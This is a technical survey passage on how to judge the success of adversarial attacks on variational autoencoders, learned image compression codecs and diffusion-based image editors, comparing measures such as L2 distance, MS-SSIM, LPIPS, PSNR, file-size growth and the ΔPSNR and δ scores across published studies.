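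An evaluator can report the probability that a reconstruction stays within r for a range of values, instead of defending one value of r. Suppose that, under the same attack, model A keeps 60% of its reconstructions within a distance of 2 and 70% within 6, while model B keeps 30% within 2 and 95% within 6. Only A passes at r = 2, but both pass at r = 6, where B is far more reliable. Reporting the range shows this reversal, but someone choosing between the models must still decide which distances matter.

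Camuto and colleagues suggest another summary, the smallest r at which the model passes. For a fixed attack, this is the median distance between the attacked reconstructions and the clean one. It needs no threshold, but it no longer gives a yes-or-no answer.

The evaluator can also replace L2 distance. The definition of r-robustness allows any norm, and the argument behind Theorem 1 is even more flexible, because it uses only the probability that a random code decodes to an acceptable picture. "Acceptable" could therefore mean any fixed judgement of the output, though the bound would be only as meaningful as that judgement. One option is a minimum score for perceptual similarity, the approach that Kuzina and colleagues took further.

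*Center Smoothing* (Kumar and Goldstein, 2021) certifies outputs under several other distances. It adds Gaussian noise to the input thousands of times, runs the model on each noisy copy, and returns the output with the smallest median distance to the others. An attacker can move this central output far only by moving a majority of the outputs. The evaluator chooses the size of the input change, and the method calculates an output radius that holds with 99% probability, so the evaluator doesn't have to set r beforehand.

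They applied it to autoencoders using total variation distance, which compares the differences between neighbouring pixels. A uniform change in brightness has a distance of zero, so it no longer counts as damage. They also certified an image generator using LPIPS.

Allowing a wider choice of distances makes the guarantee looser. For an ordinary distance, the certified radius is three times a radius measured from the samples. For LPIPS, which satisfies the triangle inequality only approximately, it is ten times the measured radius. Certifying one input took between one and three minutes and used up to a million noisy copies. The guarantee covers only the smoothed model, so it doesn't protect someone who keeps using the original autoencoder.

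## Kuzina, Welling and Tomczak (2021): perceptual similarity and distance between latent codes

Camuto and colleagues judge an attack by the L2 distance between two pictures. Kuzina and colleagues instead use a score designed to match human vision. They also measure how far the attack moves the latent code, because other programs may rely on the code, for example to detect unusual images.

### Three conditions and four measures

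Kuzina and colleagues set three conditions for an attack. The altered image must stay close to the original, the encoder must map it to a different distribution over latent codes, and the decoder's output must differ too.

For the sender and receiver in the kitten scenario, the condition on the code adds nothing. The decoder receives only the code, so apart from random sampling, the picture can't change unless the code does. The code can change without visibly changing the picture, but that would matter only to a program that uses the code directly.

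| What the evaluator compares | Measure | Sign of a successful attack |
|---|---|---|
| Original and altered input | MS-SSIM | Close to 1 |
| Clean reconstruction and output under attack | MS-SSIM | Low |
| Target's reconstruction and output under attack (targeted attacks only) | MS-SSIM | High |
| Code distributions of the original and altered input | Ω (omega) | High |

MS-SSIM, or multi-scale structural similarity, scores how alike two images look. Ω adds up a symmetric form of the KL divergence over all attacked images, where x is the original and x* the altered image:

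Ω = Σ SKL[ q(z | x*), q(z | x) ]

SKL[p, q] = ½ KL(p ‖ q) + ½ KL(q ‖ p)

The symmetric form gives the same value whichever distribution comes first. The formula is a sum, but the published results are averages. Kuzina and colleagues set no cut-off for any of the four measures, so success is a matter of degree.

### How MS-SSIM works

*Multi-Scale Structural Similarity for Image Quality Assessment* (Wang, Simoncelli and Bovik, 2003) builds the score from three comparisons between matching patches of two images, A and B. Here μ is a patch's average brightness, σ is the standard deviation of its brightness, and σ_AB is the covariance between the two patches, which is positive when they are light and dark in the same places.

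- Luminance: l = (2μ_A μ_B + C₁) / (μ_A² + μ_B² + C₁)
- Contrast: c = (2σ_A σ_B + C₂) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂)
- Structure: s = (σ_AB + C₃) / (σ_A σ_B + C₃)

The small constants prevent division by zero. For pixel values from 0 to 1, they are 0.0001, 0.0009 and 0.00045. Multiplying the three terms and averaging over all patches gives single-scale SSIM.

The four-pixel example from the first section shows what this adds to L2 distance. The model's output under attack was (0.4, 0.4, 0.6, 0.6). Treating the four pixels as one patch gives these scores:

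| Compared with | L2 distance | SSIM |
|---|---|---|
| Clean reconstruction | 0.8 | −0.59 |
| Target | 0.8 | 0.39 |
| Reconstruction of the target | 0.2 | 0.80 |

The output is equally far from the clean reconstruction and the target in L2 distance, but it clearly resembles the target by SSIM because its dark and light pixels are in the same places. SSIM also corrects the L2 result for the plain grey image, which made 60% of the possible progress by L2 distance but has an SSIM of only 0.02 with the target's reconstruction.

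MS-SSIM repeats the contrast and structure comparisons at five scales, blurring the images and halving their size between scales. It compares luminance only at the coarsest scale. The score is the product of all the terms, each raised to a power that sets its importance. From the finest scale to the coarsest, the powers are 0.0448, 0.2856, 0.3001, 0.2363 and 0.1333, so the finest details count least.

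Wang and colleagues got these numbers from eight viewers, one of whom was an author. The viewers looked at images with distortions confined to one scale and picked those that seemed equally bad. On 344 compressed photographs, MS-SSIM had a correlation of 0.969 with people's quality ratings, compared with 0.905 for a score based on squared error. But this test covered compression damage, so it doesn't show whether MS-SSIM can detect an attack that replaces one sharp face with another person's.

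*Understanding SSIM* (2020) describes several ways SSIM fails even without an attack. SSIM exaggerates differences near black, so a black image and a very dark grey one (26 on a scale of 0 to 255) score almost zero. MS-SSIM gives luminance less weight, but these two images would still score only about 0.54. SSIM can also understate differences in colour. Many programs convert images to greyscale first, and pairs of visibly different colours can then score about 0.99. An attack that recoloured a digit without changing its brightness could go unnoticed.

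The structure term can also be negative, as in the first row of the table. Raising a negative number to a fractional power generally doesn't give a real number, so an MS-SSIM program has to substitute another value. This affects attacks that swap light and dark areas, which are among the most damaging.

Kuzina and colleagues don't specify their MS-SSIM settings. The standard settings halve the image size four times and use patches of 11 by 11 pixels. They don't fit Fashion-MNIST, one of the paper's datasets, because its 28-by-28 images would shrink to less than 2 by 2 pixels. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Structural Similarity* (2021) compares widely used SSIM and MS-SSIM programs and notes that their designs differ. Scores from different papers may therefore not be comparable.

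### A smaller Ω without a safer picture

Kuzina and colleagues trained β-VAEs, with β between 0.5 and 10, on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small greyscale pictures of clothes. They then ran 500 targeted attacks, pairing each of 50 originals with 10 targets. These were latent attacks that used the symmetric KL divergence and limited the input change to a length of 1. They also ran 300 untargeted attacks, which looked for the direction in which a small input change moves the mean code the most.

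Even at large β, the outputs under targeted attack were more similar to the target's reconstruction than to the clean input's, and the altered inputs still resembled the originals. The encoder appeared more robust as β rose because Ω fell, but the images didn't support this.

The training objective probably explains this. A larger β pulls the codes for all images towards the same reference distribution. In these models, the average KL divergence from that distribution fell from 15.1 at β = 1 to 3.9 at β = 10. This makes the codes for any two images more similar, so an attack doesn't have to move the code as far to reach the target.

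Two hypothetical models, each with a single number as its code, illustrate this. For two Gaussians with the same standard deviation σ, the symmetric KL divergence is the squared distance between their means divided by 2σ².

| | Original's mean | Target's mean | σ | Contribution to Ω if the attack matches the target's code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small β | −2 | 2 | 0.1 | 800 |
| Large β | −1 | 1 | 0.5 | 8 |

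Both attacks succeed completely, and both decoders return the target's reconstruction, but Ω is a hundred times smaller for the second model. An evaluator could correct for this by dividing Ω by the divergence between the code distributions of the original and the target, which would give both attacks a score of 1. Tabacof and colleagues rescaled their axes in a similar way.

Camuto and colleagues found larger margins as β rose, which seems to conflict with the Fashion-MNIST results. Both findings could hold. For example, if a larger β raises the margin from 0.2 to 0.5, the model resists more small attacks but still fails against an attack of size 1.

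The results also depend on the dataset. In 2022, Kuzina and colleagues ran untargeted attacks on the encoder and measured the MS-SSIM between clean and attacked reconstructions, where a higher score means less damage. For each dataset, they reported the score of the most robust of three β-VAEs, with β set to 2, 5 and 10.

| Dataset | Plain VAE, 0.1 per pixel | β-VAE, 0.1 per pixel | Plain VAE, 0.2 per pixel | β-VAE, 0.2 per pixel |
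|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.36 | 0.50 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.59 | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.41 |
| Coloured digits | 0.36 | 0.75 | 0.19 | 0.50 |

A larger β helped on both sets of digits, especially the coloured ones, but made the results slightly worse on Fashion-MNIST.

### Attacking more levels of a hierarchical model

Kuzina and colleagues (2021) also attacked NVAE, a VAE with many levels of latent codes. They assumed the lower levels hold specific details and are less useful to an attacker, so they targeted only the top levels. They used 15 photographs from CelebA with three targets each, which gave 45 attacked images per setting.

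| Top levels attacked | Ω | Output and target's reconstruction | Output and clean reconstruction | Altered input and original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 270 | 0.51 | 0.25 | 0.99 |
| 2 | 281 | 0.65 | 0.25 | 0.97 |
| 4 | 328 | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.98 |
| 8 | 803 | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.99 |

Judged by the output images, the attack on two levels worked best, with a similarity of 0.65 to the target's reconstruction. The eight-level attack was weaker, since its outputs resembled the clean reconstruction more than the target's. Measured by Ω, however, the eight-level attack looks about three times as strong as the one-level attack.

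Kuzina and colleagues don't specify which levels Ω includes, so it's unclear whether the rows are comparable. If Ω includes only the attacked levels, each row sums the divergences from a different number of levels. None of these divergences can be negative, so Ω tends to grow with the number of levels. Dividing by the number of attacked levels would give about 270, 141, 82 and 100, which would make the one-level attack the strongest. This correction is rough, since the levels may differ in size and importance. If Ω includes every level in every row, the rows are comparable, and attacking more levels moved the codes further while changing the pictures less. Under either reading, a large Ω doesn't imply visible damage.

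The similarity scores are also hard to interpret because the table doesn't include the similarity between the original's and target's reconstructions before any attack. Two centred portraits already have a good deal in common, so a score of 0.51 would be impressive if the score before the attack was 0.2, but unimpressive if it was 0.45. The images give clearer evidence. Kuzina and colleagues report that the outputs took on the target's head position, hairstyle and smile.

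The three similarity columns allow a rule that needs no cut-off. A targeted attack counts as successful if its output is closer to the target's reconstruction than to the clean one. On these averages, the first three attacks succeed and the eight-level attack fails. The rule has the same weakness as other relative scores, because a smear can count as a success if it is slightly closer to the target's reconstruction.

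The altered inputs were also easier to detect than expected from their MS-SSIM of 0.97 to 0.99. Kuzina and colleagues calculated an anomaly score based on how improbable each image is under the model when only the higher levels use codes inferred from the image. The altered photographs always had higher anomaly scores than the real ones. A person might miss a change that an automatic check detects, so whether an input counts as "close to the original" depends on who or what inspects it.

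### What each attack counts as success

In 2022, Kuzina and colleagues wrote the attacks on VAEs in one general form. Let f be whatever part of the model the attacker can use, and Δ a measure of difference. With input change d, target t and perturbation budget δ, an untargeted attack solves

maximise Δ[ f(x + d), f(x) ] subject to ‖d‖ ≤ δ

and a targeted attack solves

minimise Δ[ f(x + d), f(t) ] subject to ‖d‖ ≤ δ

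They listed six kinds of attack that differ in f, Δ and the type of budget. Each implies a different idea of success, added here in the last column.

| Attack | What f returns | Difference Δ | Budget | What counts as progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent space | Code distribution | KL divergence | L2 | The code approaches the target's |
| Unsupervised encoder | Code distribution | Symmetric KL divergence | L2 | The code moves away from the original's |
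| Targeted output | Reconstruction | Squared L2 distance | L2 | The picture approaches the target |
| Maximum damage | Reconstruction | Squared L2 distance | L2 | The picture moves away from the clean reconstruction |
| Projected gradient descent (used only in training) | Code distribution | Wasserstein distance | Per pixel | The code moves away from the original's |
| Adversarial accuracy | A classifier's answer | Cross-entropy, a classification error | Per pixel | The classifier's answer becomes wrong |

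Only adversarial accuracy has a natural stopping point. The Wasserstein distance is the smallest average distance that probability must be moved to turn one distribution into the other. Unlike KL divergence, it doesn't become very large just because two narrow distributions don't overlap, so even the two untargeted attacks on the code may produce different images.

Kuzina and colleagues compared several objectives for untargeted attacks on the encoder and found that none was consistently better than the others. An evaluator who uses only one may therefore miss the most damaging attack on a particular model.

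In the 2022 experiments, they dropped Ω and reported MS-SSIM between reconstructions for attacks on the encoder. They also stopped reporting how similar the altered input was to the original, since every model faced the same budget. They had used MS-SSIM to choose that budget, limiting changes to 0.2 per pixel for MNIST and 0.1 for CelebA because larger changes made the inputs look too different. Any flaw in MS-SSIM could therefore affect both the size of the attack and the measured damage.

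### An average can hide who is affected

All these scores are averages over many images, and the damage may be concentrated in some of them. Krishnamurthy Ramanaik, Roy and Ntoutsi (2024) examined this for faces in *Adversarial Robustness of Variational Autoencoders across Intersectional Subgroups*. They trained β-VAEs on CelebA with β at 1, 5 and 10, and used the dataset's age and gender labels to draw 60 images each of young men, young women, old men and old women. They attacked the codes and measured the L2 distance between the clean and attacked reconstructions.

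At β = 1, old women had the largest output distortion, followed by old men. These were also the two smallest groups in the dataset, but group size can't be the whole explanation, because women as a whole had more distortion than men even though CelebA contains more women. Some older faces that the model reconstructed well without an attack were distorted more under attack than young faces it reconstructed poorly.

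Setting β to 5 reduced the distortion for all four groups, but old women remained the least robust. Some attacked reconstructions of older people also looked like younger people. To measure this, Krishnamurthy Ramanaik and colleagues ran a separate age classifier on the reconstructions. The table shows its accuracy at β = 5.

| Group | Clean reconstruction | Reconstruction under attack |
|---|---|---|
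| Young men | 65% | 68% |
| Old men | 100% | 97% |
| Young women | 92% | 88% |
| Old women | 90% | 77% |
| Average of the four groups | 87% | 83% |

Average accuracy fell by only 4 points, while accuracy for old women fell by 13. With 60 images in each group, the 13-point drop amounts to eight images, so the exact figure is uncertain. An average over the whole dataset would hide the effect even more, because CelebA has so few old women.

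The two measures also lead to different conclusions about β. The models with β = 1 and β = 10 were about equally vulnerable as measured by output distortion. But the age classifier's average accuracy on attacked reconstructions was 65% at β = 1 and 82% at β = 10, and a gender classifier's accuracy rose from 68% to 86%. The attacks on the β = 10 model evidently changed many pixels but changed the apparent age or gender less often.

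### Loss of variety as a kind of damage

In Lu and Chen's attacks on the latent code, the attacker can change the code and see the decoder's output. The budget limits how much the attacker can change the code, and there is no condition on the original picture because the attacker doesn't change it.

Lu and Chen count an attack as effective if it makes the reconstructions worse or makes a batch of outputs homogeneous. An attack could meet the second criterion by making a model return the same crisp 3 for every digit, even though each output would be a good picture on its own. Comparing each output with its own clean reconstruction would reveal most of these failures, but not those where the original was a similar 3.

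In an extreme case on MNIST, they aimed for an all-black image, and the largest change to the code made the decoder return almost completely black pictures. They also plotted attacked codes from Fashion-MNIST and CelebA in two dimensions. These seemed to cover a smaller range than the original codes, which may mean that the outputs were less varied. This is weak evidence, because reducing each code from 30 or 128 numbers to two can distort distances. A more direct test would compare the average similarity between all pairs of outputs with and without the attack. The baseline matters because Lu and Chen suspect that more robust autoencoders may produce more uniform pictures even without an attack.

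### Attacking the similarity score

An attacker may be able to fool a perceptual score too, since it is also a program that takes images as input. Ghildyal and Liu (2023), in *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics*, tested this with sets of three images, each containing a reference and two distorted versions of it. They used 12,227 sets in which every human judge had picked the same version as more similar to the reference. They then altered that version until the score rated the other one as more similar. In the PGD attack, each pixel could change by at most 1.5% of its full range.

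The last two columns cover only the sets on which the score matched people's judgments before the attack. DISTS, like LPIPS, uses the internal features of a neural network.

| Score | Agreement with people before the attack | Judgements reversed by PGD | Judgements reversed by changing one pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2 distance | 80% | 24% | 43% |
| SSIM | 81% | 54% | 18% |
| LPIPS (AlexNet version) | 92% | 78% | 82% |
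| DISTS | 91% | 21% | 67% |

LPIPS agreed with people most often on ordinary images and was the easiest of the four to fool. Ghildyal and Liu didn't attack MS-SSIM directly but tested it on images designed to fool LPIPS. Depending on the attack, these images reversed between 4% and 16% of MS-SSIM's correct judgements. An attack aimed at MS-SSIM itself would probably reverse more, given the results for SSIM.

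More recent scores have the same problem. Gushchin, Vatolin and Antsiferova (2026), in *BiRQA*, measured how closely several scores agree with people when ranking images by quality, where 1 means perfect agreement. Under a strong attack that changed each pixel by up to 8/255, agreement fell from 0.893 to 0.239 for LPIPS and from 0.938 to 0.269 for TOPIQ, a newer score. They also trained the scores on attacked images, using unaltered images as fixed points for the ranking. This raised LPIPS's agreement under attack to 0.532 but lowered it to 0.860 on ordinary images. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) instead builds similarity scores from image encoders that already resist attacks.

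These weaknesses matter more for autoencoders when the similarity score is part of the attack. Kuzina and colleagues' attacks targeted the latent codes and did not use MS-SSIM, so they were not optimised to exploit that score's weaknesses. An attacker who must keep the LPIPS distance between the original and altered input below a limit can control every pixel of that input, and may find a visible change that LPIPS scores as small. The attacker has less control over the output because the decoder produces it, but maximising a drop in SSIM could still favour changes that hardly anyone would notice.

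The VAE that Lu and Chen trained to withstand attacks shows why a second score is useful. The attack optimised SSIM, and under strong attacks this VAE lost its advantage over the ordinary VAE on that score. However, it was clearly more robust than the ordinary VAE when measured by LPIPS, which the attack did not optimise.

*Pareto-Improving Adversarial Attacks with Primal-Dual Regularization* (2026) reports nine measures of how noticeable an attack is, on the grounds that individual scores can disagree about adversarial images and can themselves be attacked. Attacking nine scores at once is harder than attacking one, but the evaluator then has to decide what to conclude when the scores disagree.

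## Learned image compression: loss of quality and growth in file size

A successful attack is easier to define for image compression. A codec, the program that compresses an image and restores it, should return the picture it received, so the input is a natural reference for judging the output. The codec should also keep the file small, and file size is easy to measure. There is still no fixed threshold for success, because a lossy codec discards some detail from every image, and people accept far more loss in a thumbnail than in a medical scan.

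### How a learned codec works

A learned codec is an autoencoder that also packs its latent code into a compact file. Lu, Shi and Ma (2026), in *End-to-End Learned Image Coding*, describe the usual design, a form of VAE:

1. The encoder turns the image into a latent code.
2. Quantisation rounds the numbers in the code, usually to whole numbers.
3. An entropy coder writes the rounded numbers as bits. A learned probability model predicts each number, and likely values take fewer bits.
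4. The receiver's copy recovers the rounded numbers, and the decoder rebuilds the image from them.

Training minimises R + λD, where R is the expected number of bits, D is the distortion, and the constant λ sets the balance between them.

Encoding a value with predicted probability q takes about −log₂ q bits, which is 1 bit for a probability of 1/2 and 10 bits for 1/1024. An attacker can therefore enlarge the file by pushing the code towards values to which the model assigns low probability, even if the reconstructed picture is good. Other attacks ruin the picture and barely change the file size.

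Researchers measure file size in bits per pixel, the number of bits in the file divided by the number of pixels. A raw colour image takes 24, and learned codecs often need less than 1. The usual measure of fidelity is the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), in decibels. For pixel values from 0 to 1, it is

PSNR = −10 log₁₀(mean squared error)

A mean squared error of 0.0001 gives a PSNR of 40 dB, and an error ten times larger gives 30 dB, so a higher PSNR is better. PSNR is L2 distance on another scale, so it has the same weaknesses.

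### Separating the damage from ordinary loss

Suppose an attacker adds noise with a mean squared error of 0.0001 to an image, so the PSNR between the original and the altered input is 40 dB. Three hypothetical codecs treat this noise differently. The figures below are PSNRs in decibels, calculated on the assumption that each codec's ordinary errors stay the same and are unrelated to the noise, so that the squared errors add up.

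| What the codec does with the noise | Original and clean reconstruction | Original and output under attack | Clean reconstruction and output under attack | Altered input and output under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies it | 34.0 | 33.0 | 40.0 | 34.0 |
| Doubles it | 40.0 | 33.0 | 34.0 | 37.0 |
| Removes nine tenths | 34.0 | 34.0 | 60.0 | 33.2 |

Under attack, the first two codecs return images equally far from the original. The first codec lost only 1 dB from its 34 dB without an attack, while the second lost 7 dB. The first codec's 1 dB loss comes entirely from noise in the input and shouldn't count against it, because the codec reproduced that input as well as it does without an attack.

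To correct for both effects, Chen and Ma (2021), in *Towards Robust Neural Image Compression*, proposed a score called ΔPSNR. Bychkov, Abud and colleagues (2026), in *NIC-RobustBench*, extend it to any similarity measure S and add a second score, δ. With x for the original, x* for the altered input and r( ) for the codec's reconstruction, the two scores are:

Δ = S(x, x*) − S(r(x), r(x*))

δ = S(x, r(x)) − S(x*, r(x*))

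Δ is positive if the codec amplified the attacker's change, meaning that the two reconstructions differ more than the two inputs do. δ measures whether the codec reproduces the altered image less faithfully than the clean one.

| What the codec does with the noise | Drop in PSNR against the original | ΔPSNR | δPSNR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies it | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Doubles it | 7.0 | 6.0 | 3.0 |
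| Removes nine tenths | 0.0 | −20.0 | 0.8 |

The first codec does well on both scores and the second does badly, but the scores differ on the third. Removing the noise counts as slight damage under δ because the output no longer matches the altered input. A victim of the attack would want the noise removed, but a photographer who had added film grain on purpose would want it kept. The right reference depends on whether the user wants the image as it arrived or as it was before someone altered it.

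Chen and Ma also explain why they subtract the two PSNRs instead of dividing them. If a codec always multiplies the squared change by ten, input PSNRs of 50 and 30 dB give output PSNRs of 40 and 20 dB. The difference is 10 dB in both cases, but the ratio rises from 1.25 to 1.5 even though the codec is no more fragile in the second case.

The attacks covered eight codecs and 24 photographs, with noise at 40 dB. The average ΔPSNR ranged from 10.2 to 20.6 dB, so the squared change grew by a factor of about 10 to 110 in the codec. Random noise of the same size shrank. The attacks therefore changed the output much more than faithful reproduction of the added noise would have.

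### NIC-RobustBench

Bychkov and colleagues built an open benchmark with ten types of codec in 47 versions, including JPEG AI, the first international standard for learned image compression. The benchmark includes eight attacks, which can be used to reduce image quality or increase file size, and nine defences.

Three codecs that generate plausible detail, CDC, HiFiC and QRes-VAE, were among the most vulnerable. Larger models tended to be easier to attack, with a rank correlation of 0.72 between size and average damage. The two findings are hard to separate because some of the generative codecs are also large. The correlation is also based on fewer than 47 independent cases, because versions of the same codec are closely related.

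Some defences flip or rotate the image before compression and reverse the change afterwards. Others clean the image with a neural network, and two of these, DiffPure and DISCO, gave some of the best Δ scores. But in many cases the undefended codec gave better pictures for the same file size, even on attacked images, because the defences introduced their own errors.

The same codecs generally rank best and worst under Δ and δ. The rank correlation between the two scores is highest, at 0.78, with VMAF, a video similarity score meant to match human perception. The choice of similarity measure can matter more than the choice between Δ and δ. The table lists δ scores for four versions of two codecs, from the strongest compression to the weakest. Higher scores mean more damage.

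| Codec | δPSNR | δVMAF |
|---|---|---|
| Ballé and colleagues' hyperprior codec | 2.2, 2.6, 3.5, 5.1 | 2.5, 2.5, 1.5, 1.0 |
| JPEG AI, high operating point | 2.3, 3.8, 6.2, 10.3 | 2.5, 1.6, 1.4, 1.2 |

Bychkov and colleagues conclude that, within a family, the versions that compress most are the most robust. This holds for both codecs when robustness is measured by δPSNR, but the order reverses under δVMAF. The last version of JPEG AI ranks third worst of all 47 by δPSNR but fifth best by δVMAF.

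The decibel scale probably explains part of this. If an attack adds 0.0004 to a squared error of 0.0016, PSNR falls by 1 dB, from 28 to 27. If it adds the same amount to an error of 0.0001, PSNR falls by 7 dB, from 40 to 33. The same added error therefore lowers PSNR more for a codec with better reconstructions, even though its picture under attack is still the better one.

Attacks also look stronger under a score that matches their objective. One objective in the benchmark increases the difference between the output and the altered input, which δ measures. Another, based on Chen and Ma's attack, increases the difference between the two reconstructions, which Δ measures. The first objective did more damage to 12 of 13 codec designs when measured by δVMAF, but the second did more damage to all 13 when measured by ΔVMAF.

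An attack using the first objective can succeed by adding fine noise that the codec then smooths away. This may have happened with the version of the hyperprior codec that compresses most strongly. Under this objective, its two reconstructions were more alike than the two inputs (a ΔSSIM of −0.12), while its δSSIM of 0.16 indicated damage. The third invented codec shows the same pattern.

### Attacks on file size

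An attacker can fill a device's storage or use up its bandwidth without spoiling the picture. In *MALICE*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2022) looked for small changes to the input image that make the compressed file as large as possible. They measured success by dividing the bits per pixel under attack by the bits per pixel for the clean image, and tested six codec designs at six quality settings each.

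The largest increase in file size, 56-fold, occurred with a codec whose probability model predicts each number from those already decoded and from a hyperprior, a small amount of extra data sent with the image. Files from the simplest design, which predicts each number independently, grew by a factor of only 1.6 to 2.5. The elaborate predictions that save bits on ordinary images can be badly wrong on altered ones.

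Measuring file growth as a ratio favours codecs that start with large files. A 50-fold increase from 0.1 bits per pixel gives 5 bits per pixel, while a 17-fold increase from 1 bit per pixel gives 17. The second attack uses more storage per pixel, although its ratio is lower.

Liu and colleagues also report that PSNR, measured against the original image, fell by less than 10% in most cases, but some of that loss may come from the noise the attacker added. They allowed a change of 7/255 averaged over all pixels. This appears to be a root mean square, and if so, the altered input has a PSNR of about 31 dB before compression. A codec with a clean PSNR of 36 dB that reproduced this noise perfectly would drop to 30 dB, a loss of 17%. Only two of the 36 codec versions lost more than that, so the reported losses don't show that the codecs damaged the pictures.

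Wu, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Learning-based Image Compression Against Rate-Distortion Attacks*, targeted file size and quality together, with a weight on each. They subtracted each codec's clean results from its results under attack and averaged the differences over six sets of weights. The table shows four of their eight codecs, named after the lead developer and year.

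| Codec | Added bits per pixel | Added distortion |
|---|---|---|
| Ballé2016 | 0.30 | 2,158 |
| Cheng2020 | 1.53 | 434 |
| Cai2022 | 7.64 | 311 |
| Zou2022 | 12.50 | 180 |

The four codecs in the table rank in exactly opposite orders by file size and by distortion. Wu and colleagues call Cheng2020 the most robust overall, and it beats the four codecs left out of the table on both measures. But choosing it over the other three in the table depends on how one weighs distortion against file size. An operator worried about full disks might prefer Ballé2016, and an archive of medical scans might prefer Zou2022.

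The added distortion also depends on what the attacker knows. When the attacker had to design one image to work at every compression setting, Ballé2016's added distortion fell from 2,158 to 119, lower than Cai2022's 137.

File size has one natural threshold at 24 bits per pixel, above which the compressed file takes more space than the raw image. Zou2022 reached 20 bits per pixel when Wu and colleagues attacked its file size alone. But an attack can exhaust a storage quota well below 24 bits per pixel, so the threshold identifies only complete failure.

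Lu and colleagues note that perturbation budgets and attack objectives vary substantially between studies, which makes the results hard to compare directly. They call for standard test conditions under which studies report clean performance alongside the degradation.

### Steering a codec towards another picture

In *Control Your View*, Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026) tried to make codecs turn one full-size photograph into another by changing each pixel by up to 0.08. Earlier attempts had worked only on very small images or on parts of larger ones. Their analysis is relevant to the choice of comparison image.

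For most inputs, a codec's output is nearly the same as its input. Liang and colleagues call this part of the input space the identity region. An attack that starts there first adds a faint copy of the target to the photograph, and the codec reproduces it. This moves the output slightly closer to the target, but the codec is still reconstructing its input accurately. To produce the target itself, the attack has to reach a narrower amplification region, where small changes in the input cause large changes in the output.

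They track this by measuring the cosine similarity between the attacker's noise and the faint copy, where 1 means they point in the same direction. In one example with small steps, the similarity stayed at 0.74 after 500 steps and the attack never left the identity region. With steps twice as large, the similarity fell from 0.82 to 0.21 as the attack left the region, but the steps were then too coarse to refine the picture. Starting with large steps and repeatedly halving them solved the problem.

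The distinction between copying and amplifying is close to a natural test of whether a codec has failed. But the identity region has no natural boundary, because someone has to choose how far the output may differ from the input.

Liang and colleagues also set no threshold for how close the output must be to the target, but report similarity scores and show the images. With a budget of 0.10 and the longest searches, PSNR between output and target averaged 18 to 23 dB, depending on the codec. That is low for compression, but they judge it enough to control what the picture shows.

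The attacks also enlarged the files, although they were not designed to. At a budget of 0.08, average file sizes rose from 0.11 to 0.99 bits per pixel for one codec, from 0.11 to 2.6 for another and from 0.72 to 4.6 for a third. The encoder of the fourth, HiFi-VRIC, failed to finish within 300 seconds. The attack on HiFi-VRIC succeeded when measured by similarity to the target, even though a receiver would have had no picture to view.

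## Protecting images from AI editing: judging success by the user's purpose

In the attacks described so far, someone alters an image to deceive or harm a person who relies on the model. In image immunization, the owner of a photograph adds a small perturbation before posting it, to protect it from unwanted edits. The perturbation succeeds if someone who later tries to make such an edit with an AI editor gets a useless result.

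Most current editors are diffusion models, which are trained to remove noise from images. To edit a photograph, the model starts from random noise and removes a little at each step, guided by the photograph and a written instruction. The starting noise is random, so the same photograph and instruction can produce a different picture each time. Many editors work on a VAE's latent code and decode it at the end, so the owner's perturbation can target either the encoder or the denoising steps.

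### A fixed threshold for deepfakes

Before diffusion editors became common, Ruiz, Bargal and Sclaroff (2020), in *Disrupting Deepfakes*, protected photographs against editors built on generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which a generator learns to make pictures that a second network can't tell from real ones. They counted an attack as successful if the output looked wrong enough for a person to notice the alteration and distrust the picture.

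To count successes automatically, they used a threshold instead of a viewer's judgment. A disruption succeeded if the output for the protected photograph differed from the output for the clean one by at least 0.05 in L2 distance. They chose this value after looking at increasingly distorted pictures from StarGAN, a face editor, and judging that distortions above 0.05 were very noticeable. They then applied the same threshold to one other face editor and to models that produce street scenes, horses and imitation Monets.

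The figures labeled L2 appear to be mean squared errors, because several are smaller than the mean absolute difference for the same images, which would be impossible for a root mean square. Some of the absolute differences exceed 1, so the pixel values probably run from −1 to 1. On that scale, the threshold corresponds to a PSNR (squared error expressed in decibels) of about 19 dB.

The choice of threshold hardly matters for StarGAN, because the strongest attack disrupted every image and produced an average difference of 1.525, about 30 times the threshold. It matters a great deal for GANimation, which edits facial expressions. With changes of up to 0.05 per pixel, the average difference was 0.046 and the success rate was 34.9%, so a slightly lower threshold would probably have raised the rate considerably. Doubling the allowed change to 0.1 per pixel raised the average difference to 0.098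 and the success rate to 93.9%.

### Many edits can satisfy one instruction

Researchers applied the same comparison to diffusion editors, usually without a threshold. In *Dual Attention Guided Defense Against Malicious Edits* (2025), a defence is better the further the edit of the protected image is from the edit of the original. The paper measures this distance with PSNR, SSIM, LPIPS and two other scores.

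*Semantic Mismatch and Perceptual Degradation* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) argues that the distance between the edits of the protected and unprotected images is weak evidence of protection, because many different edits can satisfy the same instruction. In its main example, someone asks an editor to turn a woman into a witch. The editor gives her heavy witch makeup when the photograph is unprotected, and features such as a pointed hat when either of two protections is applied. The PSNR between the protected and unprotected edits is 14.50 dB for one protection and 21.32 dB for the other, but both protections failed because both edits still show a witch. A threshold of 19 dB would have counted the first as a success.

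Distance scores can also count a successful protection as a failure. Suppose the instruction is to add a small earring, and the protection makes the editor return the photograph unchanged. The owner has got what they wanted, but every distance score would be low because the output is nearly identical to the unprotected edit.

Random noise can change an editor's output substantially, even though it isn't designed to protect the image. *SPIN* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) added random noise to photographs and compared the resulting edits with edits of the clean photographs. The average PSNR was 20.78 for Stable Diffusion 3 and 19.84 for InstructPix2Pix, another editor that follows written instructions. An evaluator therefore can't tell from a PSNR of 20 whether a perturbation is protective or just random noise.

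The scores can also rank the same protections differently. In one comparison of five protections in *Universal Image Immunization against Diffusion-based Image Editing via Semantic Injection* (2026), PSNR, SSIM and a third similarity score each ranked a different protection first.

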